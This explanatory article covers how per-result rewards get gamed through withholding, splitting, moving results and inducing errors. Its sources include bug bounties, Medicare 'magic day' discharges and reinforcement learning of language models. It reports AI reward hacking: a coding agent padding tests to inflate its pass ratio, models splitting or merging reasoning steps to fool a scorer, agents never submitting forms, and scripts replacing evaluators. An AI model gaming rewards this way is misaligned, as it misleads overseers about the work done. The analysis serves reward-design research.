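# How per-result rewards are gamed by withholding, splitting and moving results or by making errors to correct, and which rules prevent it

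## What is a per-result reward, and how can real results be shifted to earn more?

A per-result reward is given each time a unit of work counts as a result. Sales commissions and bounties for software bugs are familiar examples. Two newer examples come from artificial intelligence. Some companies charge by the result for the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves, according to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

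A system with a per-result reward earns more when it produces more results. Under many schemes, it can also earn more from the same work by changing when it delivers a result, splitting the result into pieces, or making a mistake and collecting the reward for fixing it.

### The choices behind every scheme

Whoever sets up a per-result reward has to decide what counts as one result, when it counts, who may claim it, and what baseline to use. The baseline is the earlier or outside performance against which the payer measures improvement. A scheme that pays the same for every result has, in effect, a baseline of zero.

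Fin's price list shows how much detail these decisions need. Intercom bills at most one outcome per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. A resolution counts when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. If the customer returns to the same conversation for further help, Intercom removes the charge, even if the customer returns in a later billing period. If a human agent joins after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help, the resolution still counts as Fin's.

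Deciding who may claim a result is harder when many people work on the same thing. The D Language Foundation, which supports the programming language D, gives contributors points for fixing bugs. Under its rules, listed in *Bugzilla Reward System* (Nitu, 2021), only one person can hold the points for an issue. If the maintainers withdraw a faulty fix and someone else writes a correct one, the points pass to the person who wrote the correct one.

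It also matters who decides which results count. In Microsoft's *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009), a programmer describes paying testers his own money for each bug they found in his code that he then fixed. He recognized that he could have kept the money by marking bugs as invalid or not worth fixing.

If a payer leaves one of these choices open, the system may make it instead. In *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, a programmer describes asking a Claude coding agent to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The prompt defined the agent's "reward signal" as the number of passing tests divided by the total number of tests, and the agent was free to add tests. It left seven hard ones failing, added easier ones, and reported 341 of 348 passing, or 98.0%. Passing another hundred easy tests would have raised the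 ratio to 98.4% without fixing any of the seven failures. The agent admitted to gaming the ratio only after the programmer told it to look at the numerator and the denominator, so the admission is poor evidence of why it behaved that way. The ratio was also only a line in a prompt, and nobody trained the model on it. Still, the formula was flawed because nobody had fixed the set of tests that counted.

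### Ten bug fixes and four exploits

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each software bug it fixes, plus 20 more in any week in which it delivers at least five fixes. The week is the test period, the span over which the payer counts and rewards results together. If the agent delivers six fixes in the first week and four in the second, it earns 80 points (60 + 20) and then 40, for a total of 120.

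If the agent instead keeps one of the six fixes back until Monday, each week has five fixes and earns 50 + 20, for a total of 140. The agent has fixed the same ten bugs, but users have waited a few days longer for one of the fixes. Moving a result means choosing the test period in which it counts. Results can also be moved earlier. With four fixes in the first week and six in the second, the agent would gain the same 20 points by bringing one forward, perhaps by submitting it before checking it properly.

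Withholding is delaying the disclosure of a finished result. It overlaps with moving results, since an agent that moves a fix to a later week also withholds it for a few days, but withholding can earn more points even without a weekly bonus. If there is no bonus and a fix earns 10 points this week but 12 next week, an agent that finishes one on Friday gains 2 points by waiting until Monday to disclose it. When the weekly bonus also applies, disclosing every fix as soon as it is finished earns 128 points, holding back all six of the first week's fixes earns 140, and holding back exactly one earns 150, because that agent collects both weeks' bonuses.

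Splitting is dividing one result into several that each earn the reward. If the payer counts patches and the agent delivers one fix as two patches in the first week, when it has already reached the threshold, it gains 10 points, raising the original 120 to 130. If it instead splits one of the four fixes in the second week, the extra patch is the fifth that week and also earns the bonus, so the gain is 30. Merging is the reverse, combining several results into one, and it earns more under schemes that penalise a high count.

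The last method is the induced error, which the agent makes, or leaves in place, because correcting it earns a reward. Suppose the payer wants to encourage careful checking and offers 5 points to any agent that corrects its own earlier fix. A fix that is right the first time earns 10 points, while a faulty fix followed by a correction earns 15. The agent gains from the faulty version whenever the second patch takes less than 5 points' worth of effort, and an agent that planted the fault already knows where to look.

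Programmers have long joked and worried about people creating bugs to be rewarded for fixing them. Willison (2002), in *You can't win*, quotes a passage from the blog *Joel on Software* about organisations that reward people for writing lots of code and fixing lots of bugs. The way to get ahead there is to check in lots of buggy code and then fix it all. The D language's scheme gives 20 points for a normal bug and 100 for a regression, a fault in something that used to work, so the largest reward goes to repairs that an earlier change made necessary. Nitu justifies the higher reward by saying that users need those repairs most, and he promised at the launch to end the scheme if it did harm. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market* (2008) tells of a company that paid testers and programmers a bonus per bug. They each earned 30 to 40 extra dollars on the first day and about 50 on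 the second, and by the fourth day the testers could find only a handful of bugs. This is an anecdote, but any reward for corrections carries the same risk, because when genuine errors run short, people can earn more by making new ones.

### Shifting, faking and tampering

When the bug-fixing agent withholds, splits or moves results, it still fixes all ten bugs and misrepresents only the timing or packaging of the fixes. If it introduces an error and then corrects it, the correction is also real, but the agent created the need for it. Cruder ways to cheat include faking a result, by submitting a patch that makes the test pass while the bug remains, and tampering with the scorer, by breaking into the ledger to raise the agent's total.

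The difference determines which defences can work. A stricter test catches the faked patch, and a locked ledger stops the tampering. Neither stops the agent from holding a sound fix until Monday, because the fix passes the stricter test and the ledger records it correctly.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use their title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples involves a per-result reward. An agent steering a boat in a racing game earned points for each green block it hit along the track, and it learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race. Every hit was real, but the designers had set no limit on how often one block could count.

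*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking, which means getting more reward than the designer intended, into reward gaming and reward tampering. In gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward as written, which a better reward can in principle fix. In tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, and the fix may be to secure the software and hardware. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) also sorts its cases by whether the agent exploits the process or modifies it. By this test, all four exploits are gaming.

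"Gaming" is too broad a word here because it also covers most faking. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, has a narrower class called "evaluation gaming", in which a model passes an automated check without a genuine solution, for example by looking up hard-coded answers. Its "reward tampering" class covers a model that overwrites the grading function so that every answer passes. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a model alters the reward in its own training so that it always returns a perfect 100. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents an actual case, in which a script replaces the real evaluator with a stand-in that always reports success.

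The line between gaming and tampering is not sharp. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out that a reward could in principle forbid tampering if the effects of tampering show up in what the reward measures. Tampering is then another way of exploiting a badly written reward. Their formal definition covers both. The true reward is the one the designer wants to maximise, and the proxy is the one the system actually receives. The pair is hackable if some policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, earns more than another policy under the proxy but less than it under the true reward.

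The bug-fixing scheme is hackable in this sense even if delay does not harm users and the true reward is the number of bugs fixed. The definition requires one policy to score higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. An agent that fixes eleven bugs, seven in the first week and four in the second, earns 70 + 20 + 40 = 130 points. An agent that fixes ten, five in each week, earns 140, so it earns more for fixing fewer bugs. Moving a fix from one week to the other does not by itself meet the definition, because fixing six bugs and then four is as good as fixing five each week under this true reward.

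Changing the bonus would remove that reversal, but it would not solve the problem in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may follow any policy, including policies that choose at random, then any two rewards that both vary are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way. Non-trivial safe pairs do exist when the set of possible policies is finite. A designer can therefore hope to block particular exploits, a more modest aim than finding a proxy that no behaviour could exploit.

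### How training turns a reward into behaviour

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, supplies the rest of the basic vocabulary. An episode is one run of the system, a sequence of situations and actions. The reward is the number that follows an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers often count later rewards for less by means of a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1:

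return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

OpenAI's informal justification for discounting is that cash now is better than cash later. In the bug-fixing example, with one step per week, a price of 12 next week is worth 12γ today, where γ is the discount factor. Waiting is therefore better than taking 10 now only if γ is above 10/12, or about 0.83.

The training method must also determine which actions earned the return. This problem, called credit assignment, is severe for language models that act as agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes runs of 10 to more than 100 turns with a single reward at the end. Some common methods give every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the run the same credit, so a wrong step at turn 3 and the dozens of correct steps after it get the same penalty.

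How training assigns credit to actions affects whether it reinforces an exploit. If the two weeks of bug-fixing form one episode and every action in it shares the credit, the 20 extra points from moving a fix reinforce the delay along with the ten honest repairs. If each week is its own episode and training never carries credit from one to the next, holding back the sixth fix lowers the first week's return from 80 to 70, and the later gain doesn't reinforce the decision to wait. The same points scheme would then train the agent to disclose fixes at once.

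One remedy for poor credit assignment is to reward the parts of a solution separately. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and in its simplest form is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A process reward model scores each step of the solution, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting reward as a sum over the steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. This is a per-result reward with the step as the unit, so it again matters what counts as one result. If every correct step earns a fixed amount, two short steps earn twice as much as one long one. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports similar behavior in training, where models broke simple operations into many sub-steps to raise the share of steps that the scorer marked correct.

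Some schemes instead reward progress, with an improvement bonus for the gain in quality from one attempt to the next. These gains form a telescoping sum, in which everything cancels except the first and last scores. If three drafts score 3, 5 and 9, the gains are 5 − 3 = 2 and 9 − 5 = 4, which add up to 9 − 3 = 6. The middle score doesn't affect the total, but a lower first score raises it. If the first draft had scored 1, the total would have been 8.

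### An exploit without a plan

An employee who holds back a sale until January usually knows why, but a trained system can learn to delay results without knowing why. For example, over many training runs, the bug-fixing agent might sometimes file a finished fix late for no particular reason. In some of those runs, the late fix lands in a week with only four others, and the return is 140 instead of 120. Training makes whatever happened in the high-scoring runs more likely, including late filing, so after enough repetitions the agent files late habitually. The agent never has to represent the bonus or reason about it, but it must sometimes file late to begin with, because training cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

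Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" in this sense, for a search that tends to move towards policies with higher reward, whatever goes on inside those policies. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that patterns of thought that correlate with high reward become more common as training goes on. That process could produce a model that plans around its bonus or one that has a habit of filing late. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from Redwood Research, argues that quite different motivations can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning scores equally well. It treats a "motivation" as a description that helps to predict what a system does, without claiming that a particular mechanism exists inside it. A run of late filings is therefore weak evidence that a system schemed to get the bonus, and a developer can't rule out the exploit just because the system's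 reasoning never mentions the bonus.

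## When does it pay to hold back a finished result, and what makes prompt disclosure the better choice?

An agent with a finished result can disclose it now or wait. Waiting pays if the income the agent keeps in the meantime, plus the discounted value of the later reward, comes to more than the reward available today. Let R(t) be everything the agent gains by disclosing in week t, and let w(t) be the income it receives that week only if it has not yet disclosed. With γ as the weekly discount factor, disclosing now is at least as good as waiting a week when

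R(t) ≥ w(t) + γR(t+1)

If this holds in every week, an agent gains nothing from longer delays either, because a three-week delay is three one-week delays in a row, none of which helps. If it fails in a single week, an agent may start waiting long before that week.

Waiting can also be risky because someone else may fix the same bug first and claim the reward. If the agent has a probability q of still being able to claim the reward next week, the last term becomes qγR(t+1), so competition has the same effect as heavier discounting.

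### Rising prices, fixed dates and running income

The examples here use a discount factor of 0.9 per week, which is steep but makes the arithmetic easy.

At this discount factor, the agent in the earlier example gains by holding back its bug fix, which earns 10 points this week and 12 the next. If the reward keeps rising by 2 points a week, the fix is worth 11.3 points today with a two-week delay and 11.8 with a four-week delay, after which its value stops rising. The agent gains by waiting as long as the reward grows by more than about 11% a week, the rate that offsets the discount.

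A reward that jumps on a known date can lead agents to withhold results for longer. If a fix earns 10 points before the date and 25 from then on, an agent that finishes eight weeks early still prefers to wait, because 25 points in eight weeks are worth 10.8 today. At nine weeks they are worth 9.7, so the agent discloses. A designer who checked only whether a one-week delay is worthwhile would catch the incentive to wait in the last week before the date but miss it in the seven weeks before that. Quotas also create such jumps.

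An agent can gain by holding back a finished result even if the reward for it never changes, provided that disclosure ends some other income. Suppose it earns 3 points a week while a project is open and 20 points on completion, and values points received a week later at 0.9 of their current value. Waiting one week is worth 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so the agent waits, and it faces the same choice the next week. If it never discloses, its weekly income is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. To make prompt disclosure as good as waiting, the payer would have to raise the completion reward to 30 or cut the weekly income to 2. A 10% weekly risk that a rival finishes first would also be enough to make the agent disclose, since waiting a week would then be worth only 3 + 0.81 × 20 = 19.2. Without discounting or rivals, any weekly income makes the agent wait.

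### A breakthrough that only the agent can see

*Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2021) works out what a payer should do when finishing reduces the agent's income and only the agent knows whether it has finished. In the model, a better technology becomes available at a random time, and only the agent sees this happen. The agent can prove it to the payer at any later time but cannot use the technology in secret.

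The principal and the agent have a conflict of interest, because the agent would be better off under the old technology if each were run purely for the principal's benefit. A manager whose subordinate has learned a new skill faces this conflict, because headquarters may want to move the subordinate to another team. An unemployed worker with a job offer faces it too, because taking the job would mean losing benefits and starting to pay tax.

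The principal commits in advance to the utility, or benefit, that the agent receives at each moment before disclosure and to the reward for disclosing at each possible date. The incentive constraint applies the condition above in continuous time to delays of every length, and also requires that disclosing be at least as good for the agent as never disclosing. The agent does no work to bring about the breakthrough, so the model deals only with when the agent discloses it.

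Curello and Sinander consider only mechanisms that no other mechanism dominates. One mechanism dominates another if it does at least as well for the principal whenever the breakthrough comes and better for some timings. They prove that every undominated mechanism makes the agent indifferent between disclosing at once, later or never. The reward for disclosure therefore always equals the value of the income the agent gives up by disclosing.

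When an agent's utility is already low, cutting a reward that is larger than necessary can hurt the principal too, as it would hurt a government that cares about the welfare of the unemployed. When it would, the principal does better to keep the reward and raise the agent's income before disclosure, or the reward for disclosing later, until the agent is indifferent between disclosing now and waiting.

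The deadline comes from how the principal spreads the agent's income over time. The agent collects the income for waiting only until it discloses, so the principal can move some of that income from late dates to early ones without changing its total value at the start. The value of the remaining income then falls faster, and because the reward for disclosure has to match that value, the reward falls too. This brings the agent's utility closer to the level at which the new technology adds most to the principal's payoff.

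If the principal's payoff falls at a constant rate as the agent's utility is cut, the principal does best to make this shift as large as possible. The agent then receives the utility level that the principal likes best under the old technology until a deadline, and a fixed, inefficiently low level afterwards.

For example, suppose the agent receives 10 a month for the first year and 2 a month after that, and both sides discount at 10% a month. Disclosure must then be worth a steady 7.6 a month at the start, 5.6 after six months, and 2 from the one-year deadline onwards. An agent that hides its breakthrough for the first six months receives 10 a month during that time and 5.6 a month permanently afterwards. After discounting, this is worth the same as a steady 7.6 a month.

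A later deadline avoids the wasteful low payments for longer but makes early disclosures more expensive, and the best deadline moves later when the principal expects the breakthrough later. When the cost of cutting the agent's utility isn't constant, the best scheme may lower it gradually. Curello and Sinander compare these schemes with unemployment insurance, where Germany and France pay a generous benefit up to a deadline and Italy tapers its benefit. They find that a sharp deadline is close to optimal if the worker's utility from consumption is nearly linear or if tax revenue matters little for social welfare. Otherwise, tapering could do substantially better.

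Even when the mechanism works perfectly, an agent whose breakthrough comes in month 14 receives the low payment from month 12, although it has hidden nothing. Exact indifference is also a weak basis for training a system, because reinforcement learning does not favour prompt disclosure over delay when both earn the same return. A developer would have to make prompt disclosure earn strictly more.

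### When holding back can help everyone

*Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) describes a different drawback of forcing agents to disclose every result. In its model, identical agents share a technology, and each divides its effort between using it, which brings an immediate payoff, and improving it, which benefits the whole group. Innovations arrive at random and vary in size, and no agent can see how hard the others are working on them.

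In the simplest version, an agent earns points equal to the technology's quality in each period it uses the technology, and nothing in a period it spends trying to improve it. Suppose a small innovation raises the quality from 10 to 11. Everyone can now earn one more point per period, but an agent that works on improvements gives up 11 points instead of 10. If the others respond by cutting back sharply on improvement, the group may miss a much larger innovation. Curello shows that a small innovation can therefore leave every agent worse off, including the one that found it.

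He then lets agents discard an innovation after seeing its size. In the equilibrium where all agents follow the same strategy, they exert more effort and get higher payoffs than in the corresponding equilibrium with compulsory disclosure. If there are enough agents and the sizes of innovations vary enough, the group's expected payoff at the start is higher than in any equilibrium with compulsory disclosure. The same results hold if agents conceal innovations instead of discarding them, provided they cannot secretly refine what they conceal.

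The argument depends on innovations coming in lumps and on the cost of improvement rising as the technology gets better. Curello's agents also earn their income by using the technology, with no payment per innovation, so his model doesn't justify delaying a bug fix to get a higher price. It does suggest that a payer who compels people to share every minor improvement can slow progress.

### Hospitals and the "magic day"

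US long-term care hospitals, which treat seriously ill patients over several weeks, provide unusually clear field evidence of delay. Between 2007 and 2012, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, paid these hospitals an average of about $1,380 a day up to a threshold length of stay, $13,625 at the threshold, and nothing for any day after it (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018, *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*). The threshold, known in the industry as the "magic day", depended on the diagnosis and averaged about 23 days.

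Officials had set the threshold because they feared that hospitals would discharge patients after a few days and still collect a lump sum meant for long stays. But paying less for stays below the threshold gave hospitals a reason to keep patients who were ready to leave.

Einav and colleagues could not directly observe when a patient was ready to leave, so they studied the timing of discharges in Medicare's records of about 587,000 stays under the formula. The share of stays ending on a given day rose from about 2% just before the threshold to 9% on the threshold day. They found no such jump in the records for 2000 to 2002, when Medicare paid a constant amount per day.

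*Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in data from 2004 to 2013. Hospitals discharged 25.7% of patients in the three days after the patients crossed the threshold, compared with 6.8% in the three days before. Among patients who had needed prolonged ventilation, discharges spiked on day 30 in 2004 and on day 27 in 2013, because Medicare had moved the threshold. For this group, the average hospital went from a loss of $1,406 per patient on the day before the threshold to a profit of $28,328 on the day after.

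Other comparisons make a medical explanation unlikely. Hospitals sent 6.1 times as many ventilator patients home on the threshold day as on the day before, but deaths, which hospitals can't schedule, did not rise. The ratio for all discharges in this group was 9.2 at for-profit hospitals and 4.6 at non-profit ones. When either of the two largest chains bought a hospital, the hospital's ratio rose on average from 8.7 to 15.1.

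Eliason and colleagues also cite press reports that staff at treatment meetings carried printouts showing the date when the payment for each patient would jump. They estimate that the average hospital kept patients about a week longer than it would have if payment had not depended on length of stay.

The hospitals seem to have planned well ahead, as the example of the jump from 10 points to 25 would predict. If they had considered only the next day's payment, discharges should have dropped suddenly just before the threshold. Einav and colleagues saw no sharp drop and concluded that hospitals had already been holding patients back for many days. Waiting was fairly safe, because a hospital had only about a 2% chance each day of losing a patient for reasons outside its control. Eliason and colleagues report a dip in discharges immediately before the threshold among ventilator patients, so some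 hospitals may have started holding patients back later.

The evidence on harm to patients is less clear. Einav and colleagues found no convincing effect on deaths. With 95% confidence, they ruled out an increase of more than 1.8% in the 90-day death rate for each extra day of stay, but they could not measure every other kind of harm. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Eliason and colleagues claimed that patients had worse outcomes, but the later abstract omits this claim.

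Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2023), in *Long-Term Care Hospitals*, later compared areas before and after these hospitals opened. Most of the patients would otherwise have gone to cheaper nursing facilities, and the hospitals left them either unaffected or worse off on every objective measure available.

Both teams used their data to model how hospitals would respond to other formulas. Einav and colleagues found a formula without a jump that would cut Medicare's payments by 4.5% and raise hospital profits by 5.1%. Other formulas would save more, but they would reduce profits enough that some hospitals might close or lower their quality.

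Eliason and colleagues simulated a return to paying hospitals their costs plus 5%. The spike disappeared, but patients stayed even longer than under the existing formula because hospitals profited from each additional day. An official proposal to replace the jump with higher daily payments shortened the average stay by about a day, while removing the incentive at the threshold altogether would have shortened it by about a week.

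### Agents that never submit the form

Developers can give AI agents the same continuing reward for unfinished work if they reward intermediate steps during training. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) discusses agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as filling in and submitting a form. An agent may rarely complete the whole task at first, so a developer is tempted to reward each step towards it. Verma warns that an agent rewarded for each field it fills in learns to fill in fields over and over and never submits the form.

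Suppose an agent has 50 steps to complete a form with nine fields. It earns 1 point each time it fills in a field and 10 points for submitting, which ends the episode. Filling in each field once and submitting at step 10 earns 19 points, while refilling fields until the steps run out earns 50. The highest possible return is 59, for filling in fields 49 times and submitting on the last step, but an agent that hasn't learned to time this can still earn far more by never submitting than by submitting promptly.

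This failure differs slightly from strict withholding, since the agent may never have filled in the form correctly, but the incentive is the same because submitting the form ends the agent's rewards. Verma's chapter on multi-step tasks offers a practitioner's warning that developers should expect this failure, but gives no counts of how often it occurred.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that in tasks that end on completion or at a time limit, a bonus that repeats at every step can favour longer runs. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone removes the repetition, though it can still change which route an agent prefers.

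They, too, argue this without measuring delay. In their experiments, a language model wrote extra rewards for small agents in simulated grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. It succeeded in 64.4% of episodes with the original reward and 38.2% with the extra rewards, although results varied widely between training runs. The extra rewards may have lowered the success rate in some way other than by causing delay.

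Wang and colleagues also used a check that would catch an agent like Verma's. It raises a warning when the average return, including the extra rewards, is above 0.5 but the agent completes fewer than 20% of its tasks. They call it a rule of thumb, since a high return with little success can have other causes.

### Deadlines and falling rewards

With only a deadline in place, an agent may still withhold a finished result until that date. Suppose the payer of the project that earns 3 points a week while it is open and 20 points on completion stops the weekly income on a fixed date. Before that date, waiting a week brings 21 points, 3 in income and 18 for the delayed completion, so an agent that finishes early will withhold the result until the income stops. From then on, waiting a week brings only the 18 points, so the agent discloses at once.

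The payer must also lower the completion reward as the deadline approaches. If the reward is 20 points at the deadline, it must be at least 21 one week earlier, 21.9 two weeks earlier and 22.7 three weeks earlier. Curello and Sinander's mechanism similarly reduces the reward for disclosure as the income left to lose shrinks.

A reward that falls over time can encourage the agent to submit too soon. Suppose an unchecked bug fix is right 80% of the time, a week of testing raises this to 95%, and a week's delay multiplies the expected value of the reward by 0.9. If a correct fix always earns 20 points, submitting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 points on average and testing first is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 20 = 17.1, so the agent tests. If the reward drops to 18 points next week, testing first is worth only 0.95 × 0.9 × 18 = 15.4, so the agent submits the fix unchecked.

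A penalty of 10 points for each faulty fix would make testing the better choice, worth 14.9 points against 14 for immediate submission. But the payer can apply the penalty only after discovering the fault. The same trade-off between speed and care arises when a model's reward falls with each attempt at correction.

Curello and Sinander rule out premature submission by assuming that the agent can disclose a breakthrough only after it has occurred and can prove that it has. They point out that proof would be unnecessary if the principal could see their own payoff immediately, because the principal could then check a claim by briefly trying the new technology. A brief trial would not reveal faults in a bug fix that appear only months later. Deadlines and falling rewards are therefore safest for results that a payer can verify quickly. They also make slow, difficult problems less attractive than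 quick ones, even when the agent withholds nothing.

### Rewards that depend on completion

Verma's remedy for the endless form is a completion gate, which grants the rewards for intermediate steps only if the agent completes the task. An agent that never submits then earns nothing, but the gate doesn't encourage prompt submission. An agent that submits at step 10 still earns 19 points, while one that refills fields and submits at step 50 still earns 59.

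The developer can remove the gain from padding by rewarding each field only once. Verma also recommends rewarding progress only when a program confirms that the page has changed, for example that a field now contains the correct value. Submitting at step 10 or at step 50 would then earn the same 19 points, and a small penalty for each step would make the earlier submission better.

The hospital formula was also a kind of gate, since the large payment depended on reaching the threshold. It encouraged delay because a hospital could reach the threshold by waiting. A gate discourages withholding only if the agent cannot meet its condition just by waiting.

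Gates can prevent learning early in training, when every attempt may fail. Many current methods have a model make a group of attempts at the same task and strengthen the behaviour in those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts score zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per group and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, more than 99% of groups contain no success. At a success rate of 10%, more than half contain at least one.

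Intermediate rewards can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds. In one of Wang and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent had to find a key and open a door to reach its goal. It succeeded in 2.3% of episodes when only the final outcome earned a reward, and in 97.6% with intermediate rewards that a language model wrote and then revised based on short training runs. Much of that gain may have come from better instructions to the language model. When the first prompt already described the common failures, the researchers found no reliable benefit from the later revisions.

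Verma therefore applies the gate to only some of the rewards. Rewards for valid commands and penalties for unsafe actions or repetitive loops apply even when the task fails, so the agent can still learn from a failed attempt. The agent can also earn a reward for confirmed progress before it completes the task. Verma withholds efficiency bonuses until the agent has made confirmed progress or finished, because otherwise it could earn them by stopping early.

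Verma reports some evidence for gating from the training of a search agent, which looks up information to answer questions. When the developers added up rewards for correct answers, for grounding answers in retrieved text and for avoiding unnecessary searches, the secondary scores improved but the share of exactly correct answers fell. They then multiplied the secondary rewards by a measure of how closely the answer matched the correct one, and this version worked. Partly correct answers still earned some reward under this gate.

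A graded gate like this also gives some reward to an agent that makes progress but never finishes. Verma recommends using one early in training and switching to a strict gate once the model sometimes succeeds.

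## When does dividing one result into several raise the reward?

Let f(s) be the reward for a result of size s. An agent that can deliver one result of size a + b can also deliver it as two results, of sizes a and b. Splitting pays if

f(a) + f(b) > f(a + b)

and merging pays if the left side is smaller than the right. When splitting takes extra work, the gain must also cover that work.

With a flat reward per bug fix, as in the earlier example, splitting always raises the total reward. Splitting also raises it when the reward for a fix grows more slowly than its size. If f(s) is the square root of s, a fix of size 4 earns 2 points, while four pieces of size 1 earn 4 in total. If f(s) is the square of s, merging raises the total instead, because two fixes of size 2 earn 8 points separately and 16 merged. A minimum size can encourage both splitting and merging. If any fix of size 5 or more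 earns 10 points and smaller ones earn nothing, an agent gains by merging fixes of sizes 2 and 3 or by cutting a fix of size 10 in half.

A reward prevents both exploits only if f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b) for all sizes. A result three times as large must earn three times as much, since it could arrive as three equal pieces, and a third of a result must earn a third as much. If a larger result also never earns less than a smaller one, the reward must be a fixed rate per unit of size, f(s) = ps.

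A fixed price per unit works only if the agent can't influence the measured size of its result. If the payer measures size in lines of code, the agent can write longer code. It is safer to measure size by the number of failing tests that the payer wrote in advance. Medical billing codes and bug-bounty rules on duplicate reports are attempts to define the unit in writing. Developers who reward a language model for each step of its reasoning usually lack a fixed unit, because the model decides where one step ends and the next begins.

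### From 19 steps to 39

*ScalePRM*, first posted in December 2025, studies splitting in detail, although its main aim was to train process reward models without known correct answers. The researchers used 113,000 worked solutions to teach Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, to mark its steps with tags. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. A second model, the scorer, commented on each step, marked it correct or incorrect, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution.

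The researchers turned these judgements into rewards in four ways:

- The process-aware reward is y, which is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no.
- The step-augmented reward is 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y, where k of the n steps are correct.
- Selective advantage starts from the process-aware reward and compares each attempt with the average of its group. It then cancels the blame for correct steps in below-average attempts and the credit for incorrect steps in the others.
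- Global step-reward gives a weight of 0.8 to the process-aware comparison and 0.2 to the individual steps. Each correct step earns 1/n and each incorrect step loses 1/n.

On three sets of competition problems, the average accuracy was 44.0% with selective advantage, 41.19% with global step-reward and 41.13% with the process-aware reward. The step-augmented reward did worst. Two of the three sets are from the AIME competition and have only 30 problems each, so solving three more of those problems would account for selective advantage's lead.

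The step-augmented reward failed because the model inflated its step count. Suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, so the share of correct steps is 0.75. If the model splits the three correct steps into twelve, the share rises to 12/13, or about 0.92, although the wrong step is still there. Splitting the wrong step would lower the share, so the reward is highest when the model splits the correct steps into many small ones and leaves the wrong one whole.

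After the weighting of 0.4, this raises the reward only from 0.30 to 0.37, while a favourable verdict adds 0.6. The small gain can still matter because of how the training method compares attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If all 16 attempts receive the same verdict, the verdict doesn't affect the comparison. The share of correct steps then determines which attempts the training strengthens, and the division magnifies even small differences.

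The training reward and the number of reasoning steps both rose steadily. One problem asked for the number bases above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. After 80 training steps, the model solved it in 19 reasoning steps. After 270 training steps, it reached the same correct answer in 39, using separate steps to say that it needed to understand the problem, introduce each number and simplify the result. If the scorer marked every step as correct both times, the extra steps did not raise the reward on this problem, since 19/19 and 39/39 are both 1. The model may have learned to add steps from problems where extra correct steps made a mistake count for less.

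Step counts also grew when the researchers used selective advantage without penalizing the number of steps, although that method doesn't reward the share of correct steps. They found that the scorer struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect. Lengthening a solution therefore changed how the scorer judged it, and no adjustment to the weights would have fixed that.

### The collapse into a single step

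Global step-reward without a step penalty led the model to do the opposite and put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags. *ScalePRM* attributes this to dividing the reward by the number of steps, n, since a single correct step earns 1 while each of ten correct steps earns only 1/10. But the ten steps also earn 1 in total, so the division alone does not favour merging.

The formula favours merging once it subtracts a baseline. Before adding up the step rewards, it subtracts from each one the average reward μ of all steps in all 16 attempts. A solution with n correct steps then has a total of

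n × (1/n − μ) = 1 − nμ

which the method rescales by the same factor for every attempt. If μ is 0.05, a flawless ten-step solution gets 0.5 and a flawless one-step solution gets 0.95. Fewer steps are better whenever the average step reward is positive. The scorer made the exploit easier still. It tried to divide the single step into parts for checking, but it typically marked the first part as correct, and the model collected the full step reward.

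When the researchers set no rules about what counted as an answer, models attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated one that they could solve. The scorer judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. The researchers prevented this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already reported a simpler form of step inflation in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained small Qwen models with a reward for a correct final answer plus a process reward model's score for every step. The scores lay between 0 and 1, so an extra step could never lower the total.

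The trained model produced many short steps that did not help solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, useless steps scored as little as 0.12 each, but the return reached 146.42. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned 5 points, less than the total for 39 empty steps at 0.13 each.

Adding the step scores sharply lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark. The smallest model solved 24.9% of the problems before training and 30.6% after training with the final-answer reward alone. With the step scores as well, it solved 11.2% after the first pass through the training data, and its accuracy fell further in later passes.

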